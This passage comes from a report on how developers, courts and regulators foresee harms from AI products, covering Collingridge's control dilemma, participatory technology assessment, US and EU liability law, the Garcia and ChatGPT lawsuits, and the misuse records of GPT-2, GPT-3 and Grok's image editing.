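He proposed making the fourth premise less true by taking decisions that could be corrected. This required someone to keep looking for mistakes after the decision, and mistakes had to be quick and cheap to fix. He called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost". He also wanted decision-makers to keep other options open, which often means using many small units instead of a few large ones. If they couldn't predict the control cost, he advised them to prefer the option with low fixed costs. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in nuclear power, large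 irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

Keeping a decision correctable costs money. Suppose the imaginary benefits office could save €200,000 over five years by closing its manual letter-sorting team when it buys the AI tool. If the tool then proves harmful, rebuilding the team will cost €500,000. Closing the team therefore saves money on average only if the chance of having to rebuild it is below 40%. A manager who knew that the chance was 5% should close the team. Collingridge argues that nobody knows this chance for a new technology, and that a manager who keeps the team can change course later.

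This answer has gaps. Correction depends on someone noticing the mistake, and experts may be slow to do so. For example, the scientist Robert Kehoe dominated research on lead exposure from the 1930s, and his findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people any influence over it.

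### Bringing other people into the assessment

Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed from the 1980s, aims to correct a technology while it is being designed. An OTA-style assessor takes the technology more or less as given and reports on its effects, whereas a constructive assessor brings the designers together with regulators, likely users, insurers and critics, and feeds their objections back into the design. The assessor may also write scenarios of how each party might react to the others. An insurer who refuses cover, for instance, can change a firm's plans long before a court or regulator could.

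This shortens the wait for evidence but doesn't remove it, since people in a meeting can only guess how they will behave later. Genus and Stirling find that work of this kind has dealt mostly with scientists, firms, funders and officials and much less with ordinary citizens.

Denmark went further toward public participation. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, developed the consensus conference, in which a panel of laypeople questions experts and writes a report. It held the first in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. In the format it settled on, the Board recruits about fifteen volunteers of different ages, occupations and backgrounds who have no special knowledge of the subject. They spend two weekends reading briefing papers and writing questions, and they help choose the experts. At a public conference lasting several days, the experts answer the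 questions and the panel cross-examines them. The panel then withdraws to write a report that all its members can accept. The experts may correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions, and the Board passes it to politicians and the press.

After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament left genetic engineering of animals out of its first biotechnology research programme. The panel's influence on this decision is hard to prove, since some members of parliament already had doubts, but parliament was expecting to hear from the panel. In 1997, fifteen citizens in the Boston area took part in a similar exercise on telecommunications and democracy, but no legislature had asked for their views. David Guston, a political scientist who evaluated the exercise, found that it had little effect on policy. The Danish Board itself lost its public grant in 2012 and carried on as a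 foundation.

Laypeople can help assess a technology by judging which consequences matter, though they can't foresee its uses any better than experts can. People who have claimed benefits, for example, might care less about the error rate of a letter-sorting tool than about whether they can reach a person when it goes wrong.

Guston went on to work on anticipatory governance at Arizona State University. It combines foresight, meaning the study of several plausible futures, with public engagement and with "integration", in which social scientists work alongside laboratory scientists so that the discussion can affect the research. The scenarios are the part that deals most directly with unknown uses. For the benefits office, an assessor might write three:

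- Clerks still read every letter, and the tool only changes the order.
- Clerks are short of time and stop opening the letters that the tool ranks low.
- Claimants learn which words the tool treats as urgent, or have a chatbot write their letters, and the ranking stops meaning much.

The assessor then asks what the office would do in each scenario and what early signs would show that the scenario was developing. Having a clerk read a random sample of low-ranked letters every week would help in the last two scenarios and cost little in the first, so the office can start doing it without knowing which scenario will come true.

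### Nordmann's objection

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to much of the ethical writing about nanotechnology. A writer might argue, for example, that if implants can one day improve memory, society must decide who may have them. Readers then forget the "if" and debate a decision that nobody faces. Nordmann thought this wasteful, because people have limited attention for ethical problems, and debating imagined futures leaves less of it for present ones. Critics who argue this way also end up accepting the promoters' claims about what the technology will do.

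Assessors can easily do the same with language models. Nobody has shown that a model can tell from a letter whether a claimant is lying, but an assessor might begin with "if it can" and then argue, as though it could, that offices will need rules on using its verdict as evidence. A more pressing question is what happens when a clerk wrongly believes that the model can do this.

Defenders of scenario work reply that they are preparing responses, not predicting anything. Genus and Stirling describe anticipation as exploring possibilities. The reply is good if assessors write several scenarios that can't all come true and look for measures that are useful in more than one, like the weekly sample of letters. It is much weaker if one vivid story displaces the others, or if the measures are worthless unless that story comes true. Nordmann may hold a similar position, since Genus and Stirling cite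 him in 2014 as favouring a search for alternative scenarios and technical options over comprehensive knowledge of the future.

OTA had largely avoided this problem by concentrating on technology that users would probably be able to buy and leaving out what might exist only in laboratories. This kept its ethical concerns close to real decisions, but made it less likely to anticipate surprises such as the Web.

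### What a model developer could copy

A developer could assemble a panel like OTA's. For a model that public offices are likely to use, the panel would include clerks, their union, claimants' organisations and software suppliers, and the developer would need to consult them while it can still change the model. It could write several scenarios for each important field of use, giving each scenario a warning sign and a response. It could also release the model in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, and keep the model on its own computers so that it can change or withdraw it.

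A model is hard to withdraw once customers have written instructions and built products around its behavior. After a year, their software may not work properly with another model. Collingridge described this kind of dependence, and it can build up within months. A developer can make withdrawal easier by giving customers notice, keeping contracts short and making it easy to switch models. Making it easy to switch to a competitor's model would help most, but the developer has a commercial reason not to do so.

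A developer assessing its own model has no independent commissioner. It chooses the questions and the panel, decides whether to publish the result, and has a strong incentive to finish before the release date. OTA's requests came from congressional committees, its board had equal numbers from both parties, and the firms on its panels could not stop a report. Outside experts can help a developer, but a developer that hires them can also stop hiring them. A parliament or regulator could commission the work instead, as Congress and the Danish parliament did, though both eventually stopped funding it.

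The developer also has little time. The 1981 study took almost three years, and a developer today would replace its model several times in that period. But the study's concerns about privacy, biased decisions and dependence stayed relevant far longer than its technical forecasts. An outside body could therefore spend a year or two studying one field of use, such as public benefits, and developers could use its findings for several generations of models. Before each release, they would then need to check only what the new model changes.

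## Foreseeability in court: what a maker should have expected

A court usually looks at a product's consequences only after someone has been hurt and has sued. The judge or jury must then decide what the maker should have expected at the time of release. Lawyers call a consequence reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the same position should have expected it. The term has no set probability, and a small chance of death can call for more care than a large chance of a bruise.

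### Negligence claims and product claims

In an American negligence case, the injured person (the plaintiff) has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the link between the two is close enough for liability to be fair. Lawyers call this last requirement proximate cause. As Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains, foreseeability comes up at three of these points:

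- **Duty.** The judge decides whether the defendant had to take care towards someone like the plaintiff at all. Most state courts consider foreseeability here, though a few, including those of Arizona and Wisconsin, have dropped it from this step.
- **Breach.** The jury weighs how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was against the precautions available. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. If two friends drive home equally drunk and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both were equally negligent.
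- **Proximate cause.** The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. A plaintiff can lose here because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected.

The classic case on the limits of duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks. They exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have expected the guard's act to endanger her. A dissenting judge thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that her distance from the accident mattered only to proximate cause.

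Cardozo had taken a broader view of a maker's duty in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer who had bought the car. Cardozo held that a maker owes care to anyone it should expect to use its product, if careless work would clearly put that person in danger. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and Cardozo thought Buick should have tested it. He left open whether the wheel's maker could also be liable. An AI company whose model goes into someone else's product is in much the same position as the wheel's maker.

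In a product claim, the court looks for a defect in manufacture, design or warnings. In most states, foreseeability matters to the design and the warnings. A maker has to allow for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, such as standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb. It also has to warn of foreseeable dangers that users would not notice. The maker has a defence if someone else substantially altered the product after the sale in a way the maker could not have foreseen.

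All of this is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because it has no narrow intended use that would make other uses count as misuse, and nearly every business customer changes the model's behaviour by writing instructions for it.

### One injury, described three ways

Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot how to get mould off his bathroom wall. It tells him to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. His window is open and he is fine, but the gas drifts through a shared vent and puts his neighbour in hospital. A lawyer could describe the accident in several ways:

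- *A chatbot gave bad advice and someone was hurt.* Any developer should expect this.
- *A chatbot told a user to mix dangerous household chemicals.* A careful developer should probably expect this too. People often ask about cleaning, models make mistakes, and a tester could try several hundred such questions in an afternoon.
- *After a long conversation about damp, the chatbot recommended these two products, and the gas reached a neighbour through a vent.* Nobody would have predicted that.

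All three descriptions are accurate, so whether the harm was foreseeable depends on which one the court adopts. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and developers to focus on the particular chain of events.

A large developer can be sure that its chatbot will injure people without being able to foresee any particular injury. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a year and one in ten million leads to a poisoning, there will be about a hundred poisonings a year, each a freak accident when described in detail. A court that required the developer to have foreseen those details would reject all hundred claims. But if foreseeing some injury is enough, every release of a popular chatbot meets the test, and the only precaution that follows is not to release it.

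A court could choose the description based on the precaution the plaintiff says was missing. In this case, the precaution is testing the model on questions about household chemicals and correcting the answers. Doing so would have prevented the poisoning whatever the state of the wall or the vent, so the middle description is the right one. This method fails when nobody could have named a precaution beforehand, which is likely when nobody had thought of the use.

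### Abungu's case for a broad description

Abungu wants judges to use a broad description when they decide duty, at least where an AI agent has injured someone. He means agents that carry out many steps with little or no human supervision. Some state courts, such as Oregon's, already presume foreseeability at this stage, and he would leave them alone. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume it but can set the presumption aside for reasons of policy, which he would limit to extraordinary cases such as threats to national security. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. He would have courts of that kind treat any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's agent as foreseeable. (A misaligned agent pursues something its makers or users did not intend.)

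Abungu's example is an agent that schedules operations in a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, so that the patient dies. In a state where courts judge foreseeability by the specific facts, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and a judge might end the case before it reached a jury. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

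He justifies the change by arguing that developers choose to make their systems opaque and unpredictable. He says they could use simpler models that people can inspect, but they prefer accuracy and scale, so they should not benefit in court from the unpredictability that results. This overstates the choice, because the alternatives he lists include decision trees and rule-based systems, which can't hold an open-ended conversation or carry out a loosely worded instruction. The choice is often whether to release an agent that can do these things. His argument still has force when applied to that choice, because a company that sells an unpredictable system usually knows that it is unpredictable.

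Abungu would not change the test for proximate cause, so the developer could still argue to the jury that a freak chain of events caused the harm. But by then the plaintiff's lawyers would have obtained the developer's test records. A judge who finds no duty, by contrast, may dismiss the case before anyone outside the company has seen those records.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American case on chatbot injuries concerns Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. The app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out his mother's account in its order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). By her account, he grew attached to characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, one of which asked him to stay faithful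 to it, and he also talked to one that posed as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from family life and left his basketball team. A real therapist, who did not know about the app, attributed his troubles to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with a character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that they would support a claim if Garcia could prove them.

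On the question of duty, Conway wrote that by releasing the app to the public the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This is close to the broadest way to describe the risk. She also noted the complaint's many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. The defendants had also argued that free speech protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

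Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported that Google said it had made no part of the app. In American law, the supplier of a component can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and so made the product defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations that kept Google in the case: the underlying model was first built at Google, the app was designed on Google's architecture, and Google took a substantial part in integrating its models. An AI company that rents a model to thousands of businesses takes no part in building most of their products, so someone hurt by one of those products would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

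No jury heard the case. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. Her order does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed it. It is also a weak guide to unknown uses, because Character Technologies had built an app for talking to invented people, and it was easy to foresee that teenagers would form attachments to them.

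### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

A chatbot sold for almost any purpose is a better test of foreseeability. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed in California in 2025 allege that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides. In Florida, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether a particular use of a general-purpose model was foreseeable.

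OpenAI's argument depends on describing the event in exact detail. The widow's side can argue more broadly that some users will ask a chatbot for help with violence, and that OpenAI had evidently thought of this because its own usage rules forbid it. She has two other difficulties. American courts often treat a third person's deliberate crime as breaking the link between a company's carelessness and the injury, unless the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. She also has to show that the answers made a difference, since the attacker might have acted anyway.

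### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate, before anyone is hurt, the risks of both its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The provider's instructions must also describe the circumstances that could lead to these risks. If a letter-sorting tool like the one in the imaginary benefits office counted as high-risk, its supplier would have to consider that busy clerks might stop opening the letters ranked low.

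The definition helps less with a general-purpose model, because hardly any use departs from its intended purpose. The provider can make particular uses count as misuse by banning them, though the Commission's draft guidelines would limit that tactic.

The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation after harm occurs. Member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026 for products that go on the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The maker of a defective component can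 also be liable, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer.

A maker can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". In a 1997 case about the older directive of 1985, the EU's Court of Justice held that similar words meant the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the maker knew or what its industry usually did. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, an adviser to the court cited research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European maker could not reasonably have known about.

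Under the new directive, the relevant period lasts as long as the maker controls the product. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers therefore has to keep up with research after release, since it may no longer have an excuse for a defect that scientists learn to detect six months later. Member states may keep national rules that deny the defence altogether, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

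Here too, the answer depends on how the defect is described. A developer can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered that language models invent facts. It could more plausibly claim that nobody could have discovered the fault that produced one particular answer. Courts have not yet decided whether the "defect" is the general tendency or the particular fault.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim by itself. A woman who lost her benefits because a tool buried her letter would have to rely on other laws, unless the loss had made her ill.

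### Rane's paradox

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a draft article, argues that the people best able to foresee harm from AI have the least reason to look for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts hold people responsible for what they should have expected, and people can usually predict one another because they share bodies, experiences and common sense.
2. They can't predict AI in the same way. A system that seemed to recognise wolves, for example, had learned to recognise snow. Chatbots are harder still, because developers train them to sound reasonable even when they are wrong.
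3. Someone therefore has to find out how a particular model behaves by testing it. If the model is not public, only its developer has the access, time and computing power to do this thoroughly.
4. The developer gains little from testing thoroughly or publishing the results, particularly while it is racing its competitors.
5. So the harm goes unforeseen until it happens, and users bear it.

A developer that finds a fault also creates evidence that it knew about the fault, which further supports the fourth step, though Rane does not say so outright. The *Garcia* complaint, for example, includes an episode from the founders' time at Google, where they worked on a chatbot called LaMDA. Employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into the chatbot's words, and in 2021 Google declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies.

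The second step is sound for odd faults but weaker for familiar ones, since many users now know that chatbots make things up. Rane overstates the fourth step by claiming that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no results of tests for harmful behaviour. All three publish reports on their main models that describe such tests, though they choose what to include. A lawsuit Rane cites over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot supports the step better. Tesla long maintained that it did not have the data that would show the cause, until an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. In 2025 a jury set the damages at $329 million, including about $243 million against Tesla.

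Ignorance is not always a good defence, because a jury can find that a careful developer would have tested. But a developer could still save money by not testing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous fault. If the fault stays in the model, it will lead to a claim for $50 million. The plaintiffs have a 30% chance of winning if nobody tested, but a 90% chance if the developer found the fault and released the model anyway.

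If the developer doesn't test, it then pays $3 million on average (20% × 30% × $50 million). Testing and releasing regardless costs $10 million. Testing and repairing costs $1 million plus a fifth of the repair cost, which is cheaper than not testing only if the repair costs less than $10 million. A developer that cared only about money would look for faults that are cheap to fix and avoid learning about expensive ones.

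### Changing the incentive

Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and also presume that nobody should use it where its decisions have a significant possibility of harming people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing studies of its model's behaviour, having outsiders test the model on a representative sample of its real uses, and letting them check the data and code. Developers that did so would be better protected in court.

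Rane's examples are a self-driving car and a hiring tool, both of which have a known use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't draw a representative sample of real uses before release, because there are none yet, though it could draw one later from records of how customers use the model. The presumption against harmful settings is also hard to apply to such a developer, because it may not know, for example, that a hospital has started using its model.

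The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. It would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could be liable for a harmful output that nobody had foreseen, but plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect under existing state law. To decide whether there was a defect, courts would consider how well the developer had tested for foreseeable uses and misuses. If the developer could not produce its test records, the court could assume they would have counted against it.

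Under the bill, the developer would remain the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and so caused the harm. Substantial alteration would not include ordinary fine-tuning, customers' instructions, or any change the developer should have known its release would enable. If a supplier adapted a model to read benefit letters, the AI company would therefore still be responsible for the model. That is a sensible answer to the ambiguity in *Garcia* about component makers. The bill's definition of a deployer is less sensible, because it includes anyone who uses such a model, even privately. If the model proved defective, a small charity whose use of it had helped cause an injury could have to pay the whole award and then try to recover the developer's share.

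Strict liability would go furthest, because in its full form the developer would pay for harm its model caused even if it had been careful and nobody could prove a defect. American courts already apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed extending it to the development of advanced AI. The earlier figures suggest how the incentive would change, assuming that a missing test raised the plaintiffs' chance of winning to 90% under either a presumption or the bill's rule on records.

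| Rule | Plaintiffs' chance if nobody tested | Average cost of not testing | Testing pays if the repair costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 30% | $3 million | $10 million |
| Presumption, or missing records held against the developer | 90% | $9 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | 100% | $10 million | $45 million |

On these figures, the milder rules achieve most of what strict liability would. The one further advantage of strict liability is that what a developer knows no longer counts against it, because it pays either way. But all the figures assume that victims sue, that the developer can afford to pay, and that a useful test exists. A catastrophe could bankrupt a company long before it had paid for the damage. For a use that nobody has thought of, strict liability would compensate the victim but would not help the developer work out what to test.

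Making developers pay for every mistake could make the people who know how a system is being used less careful. A hospital that used an agent to schedule operations, for example, would have less reason to have a doctor check the list. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses this by letting defendants recover money from one another according to how much each contributed to the harm.

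## What developers expected and what users did: GPT-2, GPT-3 and Grok

Comparing the harms a developer feared before a launch with what users then did tests its foresight more directly than a court can by looking back from one injury. The comparison requires written records of both. OpenAI kept them for two language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both models were weak by current standards, but OpenAI was frank about where its forecasts went wrong. The launch of Grok's image editing on the social network X is more recent, and regulators are still investigating it.

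### GPT-2: the right fears, several years early

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On popular subjects, about half of its attempts at a longer passage were reasonable. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses that worried the company: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It also mentioned "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

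Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics' reaction to OpenAI's caution as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to attract press coverage.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, released in February, had about 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps gave people time to study risks and benefits. Before the May release, the company considered how easily people could use each size, how soon others would build something similar, and what misuse it could see. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*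 warned that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the August model, could change the company's plan to release the full model. The assessment could therefore have stopped that release, although OpenAI alone made the decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published in November, reports a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May model. OpenAI treated the small increase since August as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

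A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but cautioned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and the model wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, the detector would flag 95 of the model's posts and 495 that people wrote.

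OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" for the four feared uses. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because anyone could run the published model on their own computer without OpenAI knowing. The company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The feared uses did arrive with later models. In January 2023 two OpenAI researchers helped write a forecast that language models would "likely transform online influence operations", according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write long Spanish articles attacking the United States, which mainstream Latin American outlets published. OpenAI's *Disrupting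 malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scammers using ChatGPT to write more engaging and natural messages. "Transform" still looks too strong for most of these uses, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people behind such campaigns were adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI".

### GPT-3: prepared for propaganda, met medical spam

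From June 2020, OpenAI let selected developers use GPT-3 through an interface rather than download it. The company reviewed their proposed uses and limited how much text they could generate. Because the model ran on OpenAI's computers, the company could see far more of what users did than if they had downloaded it.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the misuse of GPT-3 differed from what OpenAI had expected. The company had prepared mainly for influence operations, other misleading political content, and malware written with Codex, a related model for computer code. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Its early assessments had given less prominence to some of these, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

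OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, which influence operations had previously written by hand, so it limited the length of the model's output. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk. The Spanish articles of 2025 suggest that it had been right to worry about long articles too, although a length limit would hardly have stopped anyone who could paste several answers together.

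OpenAI had also misjudged who would use GPT-3. At first it regarded the model as an internal research tool, so it filtered toxic writing out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. An assessor who asked only about outside misuse would have missed this mistake.

The account is limited as evidence because it gives no figures for each kind of misuse, and OpenAI could count only what it detected. Government propagandists probably hide better than people selling fake cures, so influence operations may have been more common than they looked. OpenAI also grouped misuse it "didn't anticipate" with misuse it had anticipated but expected to be rarer, although the difference between the two matters most for improving forecasts.

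### Grok's image editing on X

xAI built Grok as a general-purpose chatbot. Its sister company X has offered it to users since 2024 to write text, make images and explain posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late December 2025, X made it easy to alter a photograph in someone else's post by typing an instruction. Users had Grok remove the clothes from pictures of real women and children, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts, and X displayed the results publicly. Much of the harm came from building Grok into X, which, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* points out, brought its ability to make such images to a far wider audience.

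In January 2026, two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images posted over eleven days. It estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The estimates differ partly because the campaign group also counted images of men and children.

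In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but that figure is an estimate, not a minimum. It is half a per cent of all the images, so the sample would have contained only about a hundred such images, and chance alone could move the estimate by roughly a fifth either way. The group that made the estimate judged images by appearance, without examining the prompts, so it could not tell how many began as a photograph of a real person. Even a much lower estimate would mean a very large number of victims in under two weeks.

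People had predicted this use. When xAI launched a "spicy" mode for making sexual images and videos in the summer of 2025, campaigners responded with a letter warning of "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", Reuters reported. xAI's usage rules already forbade pornographic depictions of real people. Other websites had offered undressing tools for years. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026, *Targeted and Ignored*) searched 200 sites of this general kind for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to these sites, 46 of them women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Some of the others had portraits beside links to an undressing tool, and for some only a search-engine record remained.

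xAI could have underestimated how many people would use the tool this way. Its preparations were thin in any case. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users a month. She also cites claims in lawsuits that xAI omitted safeguards standard in the industry, which no court has yet tested.

### The duty to assess a new function before launch

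X had a legal duty to think about this beforehand. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the "systemic" risks of their services once a year, and again before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. A platform must consider both the severity and the probability of each risk, but the Act sets no minimum probability. The platform must also take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies.

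The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar rule. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that sections 9 and 10 require a service to carry out a suitable assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to update it before making any significant change. The duty took effect in March 2025, nine months before X launched the editing tool.

Under both laws, a change to the service triggers an assessment, so a platform that adds a general-purpose model has to consider what its users might do with it, without needing to know the use in advance. This suits a general-purpose product better than a duty tied to an intended purpose. The platform also knows things that a model's developer usually doesn't, such as how many users it has, what they have tried before, and how quickly a picture spreads.

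The weakness is that the platform itself decides whether a change is "critical" or "significant", much as American biologists decide whether to declare an experiment. X has published three annual reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok. She concluded from the links between the two services that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. In one report, X calls child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classes its spread as a "low risk item". She also found that what X wrote about protecting children in general was mostly about checking users' ages and limiting children's access. This overlooks children who have never used X but appear in photographs posted by others.

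The public can read X's reports under the EU rules, but in Britain a platform doesn't have to send its risk assessment to Ofcom, the communications regulator, unless Ofcom formally asks for it. *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request, confirmed this and said that Ofcom had not penalised X for failing to complete a risk assessment.

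### Where the investigations stand

The European Commission opened its inquiry on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deployment, as required (Advanced Television, *EC probes Grok, X*). The Commission has set no public deadline (CADE, *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration*), and the inquiry was still open on 3 December.

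Other cases suggest it could take much longer. The Commission began looking at Meta's compliance in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. If it confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. X has already received a €120 million fine under the DSA, in a separate case about its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, with the US government's support.

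Ofcom opened its own investigation on 12 January 2026. Three days later X told the regulator that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures but kept the case open. In February Ofcom announced a test of X and Grok using accounts controlled by its researchers, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

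On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child abuse material. Its researchers had found that accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X then fixed the problem. Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) records no provisional finding against X. Ofcom hopes to publish another update before the end of the year, and it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

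The British law also covers chatbots only in some circumstances, so Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate service. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok.com. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing to go public.

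The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools, effective the first week of December 2026. The ban removes any doubt that providers must consider this use. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce existing ones. Shultz and colleagues support full enforcement of the ban but point out that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, which aren't subject to the DSA's strongest duties.

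### What people use chatbots for

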